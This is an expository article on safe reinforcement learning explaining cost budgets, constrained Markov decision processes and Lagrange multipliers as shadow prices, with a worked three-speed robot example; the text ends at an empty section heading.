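# Lagrange multipliers as shadow prices of cost budgets in safe reinforcement learning

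## What are a cost budget and a Lagrange multiplier in safe reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward from its environment, and over many attempts the training algorithm shifts it towards actions that earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which represents harm, such as a robot's collisions or the time a power grid spends outside its voltage limits. The designer sets a cost budget, the largest cost the agent may incur on average, and the agent should earn as much reward as it can within that budget. A widely used family of training methods enforces the budget through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that sets how much is subtracted from the agent's reward for each unit of cost.

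At its optimal value, this weight equals the extra reward that one more unit of budget would bring, which economists call a shadow price. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, traced the idea to a 1939 booklet on production planning by the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich. Kantorovich's "resolving multipliers" put a value on each resource in a plan and correspond to what Western economists came to call shadow prices. In the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the economist Schneider used the term for a price that firms calculate for internal deliveries but that nobody pays on a market.

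### A robot among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes a task in which a simulated robot must drive to a goal position on a flat floor. The robot earns reward for getting closer and for arriving, and each time it arrives, the goal moves somewhere else. The floor also has hazards, which are circles that mark dangerous ground. The robot can drive through them, but every time step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. The layout changes at the start of each episode (one run of the task from start to finish), so the robot cannot memorise a safe route. When a hazard lies on the direct line to the goal, the robot can drive through it and incur the cost, or go around it and take longer to arrive.

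A policy, written π, is the agent's rule of behaviour. For each state (the robot's position and surroundings) it gives a probability to each action. Two numbers summarise how well a policy does:

J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive time steps and c₀, c₁, c₂ are the costs. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less, and E denotes the average over many runs. If γ = 0.99 and a robot stays in a hazard forever at a cost of 1 per step, its expected discounted cost is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

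The standard model of such a task, the Markov decision process, consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the discount factor and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds the cost and its budget d. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit Eitan Altman's work of 1999 with introducing the framework and describe it as the prevalent formalism in the field. The problem it poses is short:

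maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the condition is feasible. If a designer worries about several kinds of harm, each gets its own cost function and budget, and later its own multiplier.

The budget d limits an average, so a policy can satisfy it even if some single runs go far over. This is too weak for some dangers. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's torque limit, which has to hold at every step because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. An average works well for other dangers, such as entering a failure state. If the cost is 1 on entering that state and 0 otherwise, J_C is essentially the discounted probability of failure. The unit of the budget also varies between papers. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues drop the discount and add up the costs of an episode, so their d is the average number of unsafe steps allowed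 per episode. Their software supplies the cost signal but no threshold, because they think the system's designer should choose d.

### From a budget to a penalty

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise one number and have no place for a side condition. The Lagrangian folds the condition into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is measured in reward per unit of cost. A policy loses λ for each unit of cost over the budget and gains λ for each unit under it.

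Suppose now that somebody fixes λ at some value and leaves it there. The discounted sums for reward and cost run over the same time steps, so they combine into a single sum:

L(π, λ) = E[ (r₀ − λc₀) + γ (r₁ − λc₁) + … ] + λd.

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The rest is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc instead of r. With λ = 0.5, a step that earns 1 and touches a hazard has a penalised reward of 0.5. Any standard algorithm can train on this reward unchanged, which explains much of the method's popularity.

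Some descriptions omit the term λd. For example, OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software toolkit for safe reinforcement learning, gives the Lagrangian as J_R − λJ_C. Omitting λd is harmless when λ is fixed, but not when λ must be found. If costs are never negative, the best value of J_R − λJ_C never rises as λ grows, so minimising it over λ would push λ upward whatever the budget. The toolkit's training rule does include the budget, since it compares the measured cost with d.

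To find the right λ, define the dual function as the best value of the Lagrangian at each λ:

g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

For a feasible policy J_C − d is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the policy's reward. It follows that g(λ) is at least as large as the reward of every feasible policy. Each λ therefore gives a ceiling on what the agent can earn within the budget, and some ceilings are closer than others. The dual problem is to find the lowest:

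minimise g(λ) over λ ≥ 0.

A solution to the dual problem is an optimal multiplier, written λ*. The dual problem is much smaller than the original because it has one unknown per budget, however many states the task has. For any one policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, with height J_R at λ = 0 and slope d − J_C. The dual function is the maximum of these lines over all policies, so it is convex. An algorithm that keeps moving λ downhill will therefore not get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. Training algorithms do roughly this by raising λ when the measured cost exceeds d and lowering it otherwise.

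### Mixing policies

The lowest ceiling may still be above the best achievable reward. The difference between the two is the duality gap. For a nonconvex problem this gap can be large, and we could then learn little about the original task from λ*. At first sight the CMDP is nonconvex. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that J_R and J_C are not concave functions of the policy, because a change in behaviour at one state alters which states the agent reaches afterwards.

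The difficulty goes away if one describes a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) of a policy is the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted; *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the relative frequency of visits. In symbols,

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t.

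Reward and cost then become weighted totals:

J_R = (1 / (1 − γ)) × the sum over all s and a of ρ(s, a) r(s, a),

and J_C likewise with c. Both are linear in ρ: if one averages two occupancy measures, the reward and the cost average in the same proportion.

An example shows this without the algebra. The robot could toss a weighted coin at the start of each run to choose between two policies, the shortcut through the hazards and the detour around them. Its expected reward and expected cost would then be the averages of the two policies' expected rewards and costs, weighted by the coin's probabilities. If the detour's expected cost is below d and the shortcut's is above d, some weighting of the coin brings the robot's expected cost to exactly d.

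A single policy can replace the coin flip. The set of all occupancy measures is convex, so the average of two of them is the occupancy measure of some policy that randomises its actions state by state. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) constructs this policy from the averaged measure ρ by taking action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total of ρ over all actions in s. In states the agent never visits, any action will do. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities directly would generally give a different policy, since the two policies visit the states at different rates.

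With a finite number of states and actions, a CMDP can be written as a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear conditions. One condition is the budget, and the others keep the visits to each state consistent with the transitions into it. The optimal policy may well be randomised, even where an unconstrained agent would have no reason to randomise.

Mixing policies also shows that if every policy that is optimal without the budget costs more than d, then any policy that is optimal within the budget costs exactly d. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this by contradiction. If an optimal policy within the budget cost less than d, mixing in a small enough share of an unconstrained optimal policy would raise the reward while keeping the cost below d, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

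### When the two problems agree

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the lowest ceiling equals the best achievable reward under three conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded. Some policy must be strictly feasible, with J_C(π) < d, a requirement known as Slater's condition. The maximisation must run over all stochastic policies, so that every mixture is available. (The paper writes each constraint as a reward that must stay above a floor, which is equivalent to a cost below a budget with the sign reversed.) For finite CMDPs the result is older, and *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) credits it to Altman. A neural network of fixed size cannot represent every policy, so in practice the third condition holds only approximately. Paternain and colleagues show that a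 rich enough network can make the resulting loss arbitrarily small.

When the two problems agree, a useful fact about λ* follows in a few steps. Let π* be the best feasible policy. Its Lagrangian at λ* equals J_R(π*) plus λ* times the unspent budget d − J_C(π*), and this extra term cannot be negative. But g(λ*), the largest value the Lagrangian can take at λ*, is exactly J_R(π*). The extra term must therefore be zero:

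λ* (d − J_C(π*)) = 0.

Either the best policy uses its whole budget or the optimal multiplier is zero. This rule is called complementary slackness, and *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, treats it for constrained problems in general. Koopmans gives the same rule for production plans, where a good has a price of zero if the plan uses less of it than is available. If the robot's fastest route already avoids the hazards, the budget changes nothing and λ* = 0. The multiplier can also be zero when the best policy happens to use the whole budget.

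### Choosing the penalty or choosing the budget

A simpler procedure is for the designer to pick λ by judgement and train once on r − λc, without a budget. Many people have worked this way, but training then determines the cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the drawback with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine λ at the start and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the more profitable policy. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate, the budget d, and let training adjust λ until the car meets it.

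The objection to a fixed penalty is mainly that it is hard to choose. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer has no formula, checkable before training, for converting a desired level of safety into the right penalty. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may leave the agent unable to learn anything, so finding a good value means trying many. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports the return and cost produced by 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated tasks. The best value depended heavily on the task. A fixed penalty is also likely to transfer poorly between tasks because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer doubles every reward in a task, a fixed λ penalizes cost half as much relative to reward, and the cost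 may rise. Under a budget, the same policies remain optimal and λ* doubles.

In principle the two procedures are closely related. Paternain and colleagues note that penalties and budgets trace out the same frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both reward and cost. But even when λ* is known, the penalised reward alone does not single out the right policy, and the condition J_C ≤ d is still needed. Suppose the robot has only the shortcut and the detour to choose from, and the budget lies between their costs. At λ* the two have the same penalised reward, and so does every mixture of them. An algorithm that trains on r − λ*c may therefore return the shortcut, which breaks the budget, instead of the mixture whose cost is exactly d.

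Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which less cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A budget can be set at that point, whereas a fixed penalty keeps making the agent give up reward for reductions in cost that nobody needs. This argument is persuasive where such a point exists, as it may for minor scrapes. It is less persuasive where every further reduction in harm is worth something, because the designer who sets the budget d is then deciding how much harm to accept. Ray and colleagues report a more general objection, that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that a cost function such as "do not strike a human" should carry over from one task to another more easily than a reward function does, though they offer this as a conjecture.

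Their experiments compared a standard algorithm, PPO, with a version that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, across 18 robot tasks with three random seeds each. With the multiplier, the average overshoot of the budget was about 3 per cent of PPO's, and the average return was 24 per cent of PPO's. The budget itself may account for only part of that lost return. Some of the loss may come from training that stopped short of the best policy that stays within the budget, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

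## Why does the optimal multiplier equal the reward gained per unit of extra budget?

The best reward an agent can earn depends on its cost budget, and the perturbation function V(d) describes that dependence. For each budget d, it is the reward of the best policy that stays within d:

V(d) = max over π of J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

V is undefined below the minimum achievable cost d_min, because no policy can meet such a budget. Above d_min, V never falls as d grows. It is also concave, so each further unit of budget adds at most as much reward as the unit before it. Because V is concave, the optimal multiplier λ* is the slope of a line that touches the graph of V at the chosen budget. Where the graph has a single slope, λ* equals that slope, which is the reward gained per unit of extra budget.

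### A robot with three speeds

A robot with one state and three actions gives an example that can be solved by hand. At each step it drives slowly (reward 2, cost 1), at medium speed (reward 6, cost 2), or fast (reward 8, cost 4), so a policy is three probabilities, one per speed. To keep the numbers small, J_R and J_C are averages per step here, which are the discounted sums multiplied by 1 − γ. This scales reward and cost by the same factor, so λ* does not change.

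With a budget of 1 the robot must always drive slowly, and V(1) = 2. If the budget rises to 1.1, the robot can drive at medium speed in a tenth of its steps. This adds 0.1 × (6 − 2) = 0.4 to its reward and 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1 to its cost, so it gains 4 units of reward per unit of cost. The same exchange remains available until d = 2, where the robot always drives at medium speed and earns 6. After that it can earn more only by driving fast, which brings 2 more units of reward for 2 more units of cost, or 1 per unit. At d = 4 it always drives fast and earns 8, and no larger budget can improve on that. In symbols,

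V(d) = 4d − 2 for d from 1 to 2,

V(d) = d + 4 for d from 2 to 4,

V(d) = 8 for d above 4.

The robot could also meet a budget of 2 by mixing slow and fast driving. It would drive fast in a third of its steps and earn 4 on average, which is 2 less than it earns at a steady medium speed.

### Why V never falls and is concave

Any policy that meets a budget also meets every larger budget, so raising the budget only adds policies to choose from.

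Concavity follows from mixing policies. Take two budgets d₁ and d₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂ and occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂. Pick a weight α between 0 and 1 and form the average ρ = αρ₁ + (1 − α)ρ₂. Some policy π has this occupancy measure, and since reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure,

J_C(π) = αJ_C(π₁) + (1 − α)J_C(π₂) ≤ αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂,

J_R(π) = αV(d₁) + (1 − α)V(d₂).

So π meets the averaged budget and earns the averaged reward. The best policy for the averaged budget earns at least as much:

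V(αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂) ≥ αV(d₁) + (1 − α)V(d₂).

This inequality is the definition of a concave function. For the robot, an even mix of the best policies for budgets 1 and 4 costs 2.5 and earns a reward of 5, while the best policy for a budget of 2.5 earns 6.5.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) prove both properties for any number of budgets at once in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They write each constraint as a utility that must stay above a floor, and a perturbation ξ raises that floor. A utility is a cost with its sign reversed, so a negative ξ corresponds to extra budget. Their result that the best reward never rises as ξ increases therefore means that V never falls as d increases.

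Their proof of concavity needs no condition on the robot's dynamics or rewards. Other kinds of machine learning lack this guarantee. For supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) have to assume in *Resilient Constrained Learning* that the corresponding function has the right shape. They justify this assumption for convex losses and some nonconvex ones.

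Concavity requires that the agent can mix policies. Suppose the robot can only select one speed and keep it forever. Its best reward is then 2 for budgets from 1 up to 2, jumps to 6 at d = 2, and jumps to 8 at d = 4. At d = 1.5, an extra 0.1 of budget adds no reward, while an extra 0.5 adds 4. The dual function is still the same as for a robot that can mix, because for every λ some single speed earns the highest penalised reward. The dual problem at d = 1.5 therefore gives λ* = 4, which is the slope of the mixing robot's reward curve, and an upper bound of 4 on the reward, although the one-speed robot can earn only 2. Policy networks that output probabilities avoid this extreme case.

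### Why λ* is a slope of V

For each λ, the dual function is a ceiling on the reward of every policy within the budget. Writing the budget into it explicitly,

g(λ; d) = max over π of [J_R(π) − λJ_C(π)] + λd.

The budget appears only in the last term. If d changes to d′, the ceiling at λ therefore moves by exactly λ(d′ − d), whatever the task. Now take λ* for the original budget d and use it as a ceiling for d′:

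V(d′) ≤ g(λ*; d′) = g(λ*; d) + λ*(d′ − d) = V(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

The inequality holds because g is an upper bound on V at every budget, and the last step holds because the duality gap at d is zero. The right-hand side is a straight line in d′ with slope λ*. It meets the graph of V at d and lies on or above it everywhere else, so λ* is a supergradient of V at d.

This argument predates its use in reinforcement learning. Boyd and Vandenberghe present it as the standard sensitivity analysis of convex optimisation. They minimise a cost, whereas a CMDP maximises reward, so their line lies below the curve and slopes downward as the constraint loosens.

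The converse also holds. Suppose a line through the graph of V at d has slope λ and lies on or above the graph at every budget. The slope cannot be negative, because V never falls and a falling line would end up below it. Take any policy π. It meets a budget equal to its own cost, so

J_R(π) ≤ V(J_C(π)) ≤ V(d) + λ(J_C(π) − d).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ) ≤ V(d) for every policy π, so the ceiling g(λ; d) is at most V(d). No ceiling can be lower than V(d), so g(λ; d) = V(d) and λ solves the dual problem.

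Ding and colleagues state the two directions as one equivalence. A geometric multiplier is a weight λ ≥ 0 for which the largest value of the Lagrangian equals the best achievable reward. In the convention used here, their result is that λ is a geometric multiplier for budget d exactly when λ is a supergradient of V at d.

The equivalence also explains why the duality gap is zero in a finite CMDP. A concave function has at least one touching line at every point inside its domain, so for any budget d above d_min, some slope λ gives g(λ; d) = V(d). Slater's condition, that some policy costs strictly less than d, ensures that d is inside the domain. Budgets at or near d_min need separate treatment.

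Ding and colleagues derive a related identity, which in this convention reads

max over π of [J_R(π) − λJ_C(π)] = max over d′ of [V(d′) − λd′].

An agent trained on the penalised reward r − λc, with no budget, in effect selects its own budget. It takes on more cost until another unit would add less than λ in reward. With λ = 2, the three-speed robot drives at medium speed, because moving from slow to medium adds 4 in reward per unit of cost and moving from medium to fast adds only 1.

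### From touching line to derivative

A touching line limits the slope of V on each side of d. For a small t > 0, the inequality above gives

(V(d + t) − V(d)) / t ≤ λ* ≤ (V(d) − V(d − t)) / t.

The left-hand ratio is the reward gained per unit when the budget loosens, and the right-hand ratio is the reward lost per unit when it tightens. If V is differentiable at d, both tend to V′(d) as t shrinks, and therefore

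V′(d) = λ*.

This is the shadow price in its simplest form.

A designer might expect that computing V′(d) requires knowing how the best policy changes with the budget. That turns out to be unnecessary, and the general principle behind it is the envelope theorem. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes that GPT helped to draft, explains it through the perturbed Lagrangian. By complementary slackness, V(d) equals the Lagrangian at the best policy and the best multiplier:

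V(d) = J_R(π*) − λ*(J_C(π*) − d).

Changing d can affect the right-hand side through π*, through λ*, and through the d written in the formula. The change in π* has no first-order effect because π* already maximises the Lagrangian. The change in λ* has none either. If the budget binds, the change is multiplied by J_C(π*) − d, which is zero. If the best policy has budget to spare, λ* is zero and stays zero. The first-order effect therefore comes only from the explicit d, whose coefficient is λ*.

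At d = 1.5, the robot's best policy is to drive slowly half the time and at medium speed the other half, and λ* = 4. Its penalised reward is 2 − 4 × 1 = −2 when it drives slowly and 6 − 4 × 2 = −2 at medium speed, so shifting probability between the two speeds leaves it unchanged. If the budget rises by 0.1, V rises by λ* × 0.1 = 0.4, which we can calculate without finding the new probabilities.

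V(d) is the reward of the best policy for budget d, so a larger budget raises the reward only after the policy changes. Lee stresses that the formula predicts the best performance after a new optimisation, not the performance of the old solution. If the designer raises the robot's budget from 1.5 to 1.6 without retraining it, its reward stays at 4.

### Finding the robot's price from the dual

For a given λ, the robot's best penalised reward is the largest of 2 − λ, 6 − 2λ and 8 − 4λ. Fast driving is best when λ is below 1, medium when λ is between 1 and 4, and slow when λ is above 4. With a budget of 1.5, the dual function is

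g(λ) = 8 − 2.5λ for λ from 0 to 1,

g(λ) = 6 − 0.5λ for λ from 1 to 4,

g(λ) = 2 + 0.5λ for λ above 4.

The ceiling falls until λ = 4 and rises afterwards, so λ* = 4 and the lowest ceiling is 4. At this λ, slow and medium driving both give −2, while fast driving gives 8 − 16 = −8, so the best policy never drives fast. Because λ* is positive, complementary slackness requires a cost of exactly 1.5, which the robot reaches by splitting its steps equally between slow and medium. It then earns (2 + 6) / 2 = 4, which equals the lowest ceiling.

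With a budget of 3, the three pieces become 8 − λ, 6 + λ and 2 + 2λ, and their maximum is smallest at λ* = 1, where it equals 7. Medium and fast driving now tie with a penalized reward of 4, while slow driving gets 1. An even mix of medium and fast driving has an average cost of 3 and an average reward of 7.

The same calculation is a linear program. Let x, y and z be the shares of steps that the robot spends on slow, medium and fast driving. The original problem is

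maximise 2x + 6y + 8z, subject to x + y + z = 1, x + 2y + 4z ≤ d, and x, y, z ≥ 0.

Every linear program has a dual with one unknown per condition. Here the unknowns are a number w for the condition that the shares add up to 1, and λ for the budget:

minimise w + λd, subject to w + λ ≥ 2, w + 2λ ≥ 6, w + 4λ ≥ 8, and λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the smallest w that satisfies the three conditions is the largest of 2 − λ, 6 − 2λ and 8 − 4λ. So w is the best penalised reward, w + λd is g(λ), and the dual linear program is the dual problem in another notation. In a CMDP with many states there is one w(s) for each state s. The dual program then minimises the average of w(s) over the starting states plus λd, subject to

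w(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ × the expected value of w at the next state,

for every state s and action a. For a fixed λ, the minimising w(s) is the value function of the penalised problem, that is, the best penalised reward an agent can collect from s onwards.

The region that the dual conditions allow has three corners for the robot. In the order (w, λ) they are (8, 0), (4, 1) and (−2, 4). The budget d does not appear in the conditions, so the corners stay where they are when d changes. At each corner the objective is a straight line in d whose slope is that corner's λ, and for any budget of at least 1

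V(d) = the smallest of 8, 4 + d and −2 + 4d.

These are the three pieces of V found earlier by following the robot's speeds. Below d = 1, the dual objective has no minimum because it keeps falling as λ grows. This matches the fact that no policy is feasible there.

Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the same observation for finite CMDPs in general, since the budgets in their linear program also appear only on the right-hand side of the constraints. They prove that if a policy is optimal for one budget, any policy that uses only the same actions in each state is optimal for a budget equal to its own cost. The proof keeps the same dual variables, so the price does not change.

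With a single budget, there is an optimal policy that randomizes in at most one state, and between only two actions there. As the budget changes, only the probability in that state has to change, until it reaches 0 or 1. For example, as the three-speed robot's budget d goes from 1 to 2, its probability of driving slowly is 2 − d and the multiplier stays at 4.

Early work on how CMDP solutions respond to changes studied parameters other than the cost budget. In *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) related several constrained problems to one generic linear program and used it to examine how the optimal value and policy respond to the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the cost functions. Ding and colleagues cite this work as a precursor and say that theirs differs by focusing on the constraint levels. *Sensitivity analysis and optimal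 ultimately stationary deterministic policies in some constrained discounted cost models* (2010) also studies changes to the cost bound, and uses this analysis to improve an algorithm for finding policies that eventually stop randomising.

### Kinks and prices that are not unique

At d = 2 the graph of V has a kink, because its slope is 4 on the left and 1 on the right. Any line through that point with a slope from 1 to 4 lies on or above the graph. The middle piece of the dual function at d = 2 is 6 − 2λ + 2λ = 6, which is constant, so every λ from 1 to 4 is an optimal multiplier.

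The change in optimal reward per unit of budget then depends on the direction of the change. Loosening the budget raises the optimal reward by 1 per unit, the smallest optimal multiplier, and tightening it lowers the reward by 4 per unit, the largest. A solver that returns λ = 2.5 has solved the dual problem correctly, but 2.5 is neither the gain from loosening nor the loss from tightening. Hounie and colleagues note that the set of subgradients usually contains more than one element, but contains only the slope where the function is differentiable.

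A designer may choose a budget that falls exactly on a kink, because kinks lie at the costs of deterministic policies, such as always driving at medium speed. This can happen when the designer measures the cost of an existing rule of that kind and adopts it as the budget. A budget chosen at random would almost never fall on a kink, since the graph of V for a finite CMDP consists of finitely many straight pieces and kinks occur only where two of them meet. Just beside a kink, λ* is unique but holds over a very short range. At d = 1.99, the robot's λ* is 4, and this rate applies to only the next 0.01 of budget.

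Redundant constraints cause another kind of ambiguity, which Lee mentions as a limit of the shadow-price reading. Suppose a designer limits the robot's cost to 1.5 per step and, by oversight, also limits twice the cost to 3, which is the same requirement. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ can then take any non-negative values with λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 4, so a solver might put the whole price on either constraint or divide it between them. Loosening only one budget doesn't increase the reward, because the other still binds, even if the solver reported a price of 4 for the first. The designer has to loosen both together to find how much reward extra budget adds.

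### Changes of real size

The derivative describes very small changes, but designers usually consider larger ones. The touching line covers these too, because it lies on or above the graph of V at every budget. For any change Δ > 0, it gives

V(d + Δ) − V(d) ≤ λ*Δ and V(d) − V(d − Δ) ≥ λ*Δ.

So λ*Δ is the most a designer can gain by loosening the budget by Δ, and the least the designer will lose by tightening it by Δ. For the robot:

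| Budget d | λ* | Change | λ* times the change | Actual effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | loosen by 0.5 | 2 | gain of 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | loosen by 1 | 4 | gain of 2.5 |
| 1.99 | 4 | loosen by 1 | 4 | gain of 1.03 |
| 3 | 1 | tighten by 1 | 1 | loss of 1 |
| 3 | 1 | tighten by 2 | 2 | loss of 5 |

At d = 1.5, the shadow price of 4 overestimates the gain from one more unit of budget, which is 2.5, because reward rises by 4 per unit over the first half-unit but only 1 per unit over the second. The estimate is exact as long as the budget stays on the same straight piece of the reward curve.

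Boyd and Vandenberghe conclude that a large multiplier guarantees a large loss of reward if the constraint is tightened, and a small multiplier guarantees a small gain if it is loosened. But a large multiplier doesn't guarantee a large gain from loosening, as d = 1.99 shows, and a small one doesn't guarantee a small loss from tightening. At d = 3, a designer who sees λ* = 1 and concludes that the budget can safely be cut by 2 would lose five of the robot's seven units of reward.

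Concavity also means that the optimal multiplier never rises as the budget grows, as Ding and colleagues and Hounie and colleagues each prove in their own settings. The designer can therefore estimate the gain better by solving the problem again at the new budget d′ > d. The gain V(d′) − V(d) must lie between λ*(d′) × (d′ − d) and λ*(d) × (d′ − d). If the budget rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the multipliers are 4 and 1, so the gain lies between 1 and 4. If the two multipliers are equal, the gain is known exactly.

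### Units and scale

Like any λ, λ* is measured in reward per unit of cost, so interpreting it requires knowing both units. Lee gives an engineering example in which the objective is money and the constraint limits power, so the multiplier is in dollars per kilowatt. For the robot among hazards, it would be in reward points per unsafe step.

In *CLAUSE*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025) train three cooperating agents to answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The agents have separate budgets, each in its own unit, for the edits they make to their working set of facts, the steps they take, and the tokens of text they select. Each budget has its own multiplier, which the paper calls a resource price. One agent makes an edit only if the edit's score exceeds the price of edits times the edit's cost.

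The three multipliers are in reward per edit, reward per step and reward per token, so comparing them requires multiplying each by a realistic change in its own budget. Suppose the multiplier is 0.2 for edits and 0.001 for tokens. If a designer can offer a thousand more tokens but only one more edit, the tokens would add about 1 to the reward and the edit about 0.2, so the token budget may be the more valuable one to relax.

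Rescaling the cost has the opposite effect on λ* to rescaling the reward. Doubling every cost and the budget leaves the task unchanged but halves λ*. For the three-speed robot at d = 1.5, this raises the budget to 3 and lowers λ* from 4 to 2. The maximum gain predicted for a given real relaxation of the budget stays the same, because λ* is half as large but the relaxation is twice as many units.

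Adding a constant to every step's reward leaves λ* unchanged, because it raises V by the same amount at every budget. Quoting the gain as a percentage of the reward removes the units, but the percentage depends on where the reward's zero lies, which is an arbitrary choice in most reinforcement learning tasks. At d = 1.5 the robot's reward is 4 and λ* is also 4, so one per cent more budget raises the reward by 4 × 0.015 = 0.06, or 1.5 per cent. If every step earned 10 points more, the reward would be 14 and the same 0.06 would be about 0.4 per cent.

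λ* can change a great deal if reward and cost are measured over time in different ways. Dividing both sums by the same factor has no effect, as the robot's per-step averages showed. But suppose the reward is a discounted sum with γ = 0.99 and the budget limits the average cost per step. The robot's reward at d = 1.5 is then 400 instead of 4, the budget is still 1.5, and λ* is 400. Multipliers from different papers or software can be compared only if they were calculated with the same convention for reward and the same convention for cost.

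### When the price is zero

If the budget is above 4, the robot always drives fast, has budget left over and has λ* = 0. In general, a zero multiplier means that a small relaxation has no first-order benefit, so any gain is negligible compared with the size of the change. A larger relaxation may still help. For example, with a budget of 2.5, the robot that must keep to a single speed drives at medium speed and incurs a cost of 2. A slightly larger budget would not help, but a budget of 4 would let it drive fast and earn 8 instead of 6.

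In a CMDP where the agent can mix policies, λ* = 0 makes the touching line horizontal, so V(d′) ≤ V(d) for every d′, and no increase in the budget, however large, can raise the reward. But λ* = 0 does not determine how much reward the agent would lose if the budget were tightened. At d = 5, the robot can give up one unit of budget without losing any reward, but giving up three would reduce its reward by 2 units.

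A budget can also be fully used and still have a shadow price of zero. In a robot version of an exercise from Lee, the robot can choose any speed x, with cost x and reward −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3. For budgets up to 3, the robot drives exactly at the limit, so V(d) = −(3 − d)² and λ* = 2(3 − d). The graph of V has no kinks, and its slope shrinks smoothly to zero at d = 3, where the robot uses its whole budget but λ* = 0. Tightening the budget by 0.1 from there lowers the reward by only 0.01. For the three-speed robot at d = 4, zero is also an optimal multiplier, but so is every value up to 1, and tightening the budget by 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.1.

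## Does a large multiplier mean that the budget can hardly be met?

A large multiplier λ* means that the budget d is close to d_min, the lowest cost any policy can reach, only when λ* is large compared with the range of rewards at stake. A small λ* does not show that the budget is far from d_min, because λ* can stay modest right up to the point where the budget becomes infeasible. A multiplier that keeps growing during training is a separate matter, because the budget may be infeasible, in which case no optimal multiplier exists.

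### How a high price limits the slack

Tightening a budget costs at least λ* in reward for each unit removed, because the touching line lies on or above the graph of V. Tightening from d all the way to d_min therefore gives

λ*(d − d_min) ≤ V(d) − V(d_min) ≤ B,

where B is the range of V, the best reward without any budget minus the best reward at d_min. The slack is therefore at most B/λ*.

For the three-speed robot, B = 8 − 2 = 6. At a budget of 1.5 the multiplier is 4, so the slack is at most 6/4 = 1.5. The true slack is 0.5. Replacing B with V(d) − V(d_min) = 2 tightens the bound to 2/4 = 0.5, which is exact because V is a straight line between d_min and d.

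A designer can often bound B before any training. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every policy's return lies between 0 and 100, so B ≤ 100. An optimal multiplier of 50 then limits the slack to 2. This is small if the cost at each step also lies between 0 and 1, since J_C can then range from 0 to 100. With λ* = 1, the limit is 100, which is no tighter than the range of J_C itself.

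Convergence proofs for multiplier methods use the same inequality in the other direction. They assume Slater's condition with a margin: *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), for example, requires a policy π₀ whose expected cost is at least δ below every budget. For a single budget, the dual function at λ* is at least as large as the Lagrangian of π₀, so

V(d) = g(λ*) ≥ J_R(π₀) + λ*δ, and hence λ* ≤ (V(d) − J_R(π₀)) / δ.

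*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) caps its multiplier at 2/δ, a bound of the same form. The proofs use a known slack to bound the multiplier, while a designer reasons in the other direction, from the multiplier to a bound on the slack.

The ceiling also gives an easy way to check a training run. Suppose an engineer has a cautious hand-written controller for the robot with a cost of 1.1 and a reward of 2.4. With a budget of 1.5, δ is 0.4, and since no policy has a reward above 8, λ* can be at most 5.6/0.4 = 14. If training produces a multiplier of 30, that multiplier is not optimal.

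### A modest price at the edge

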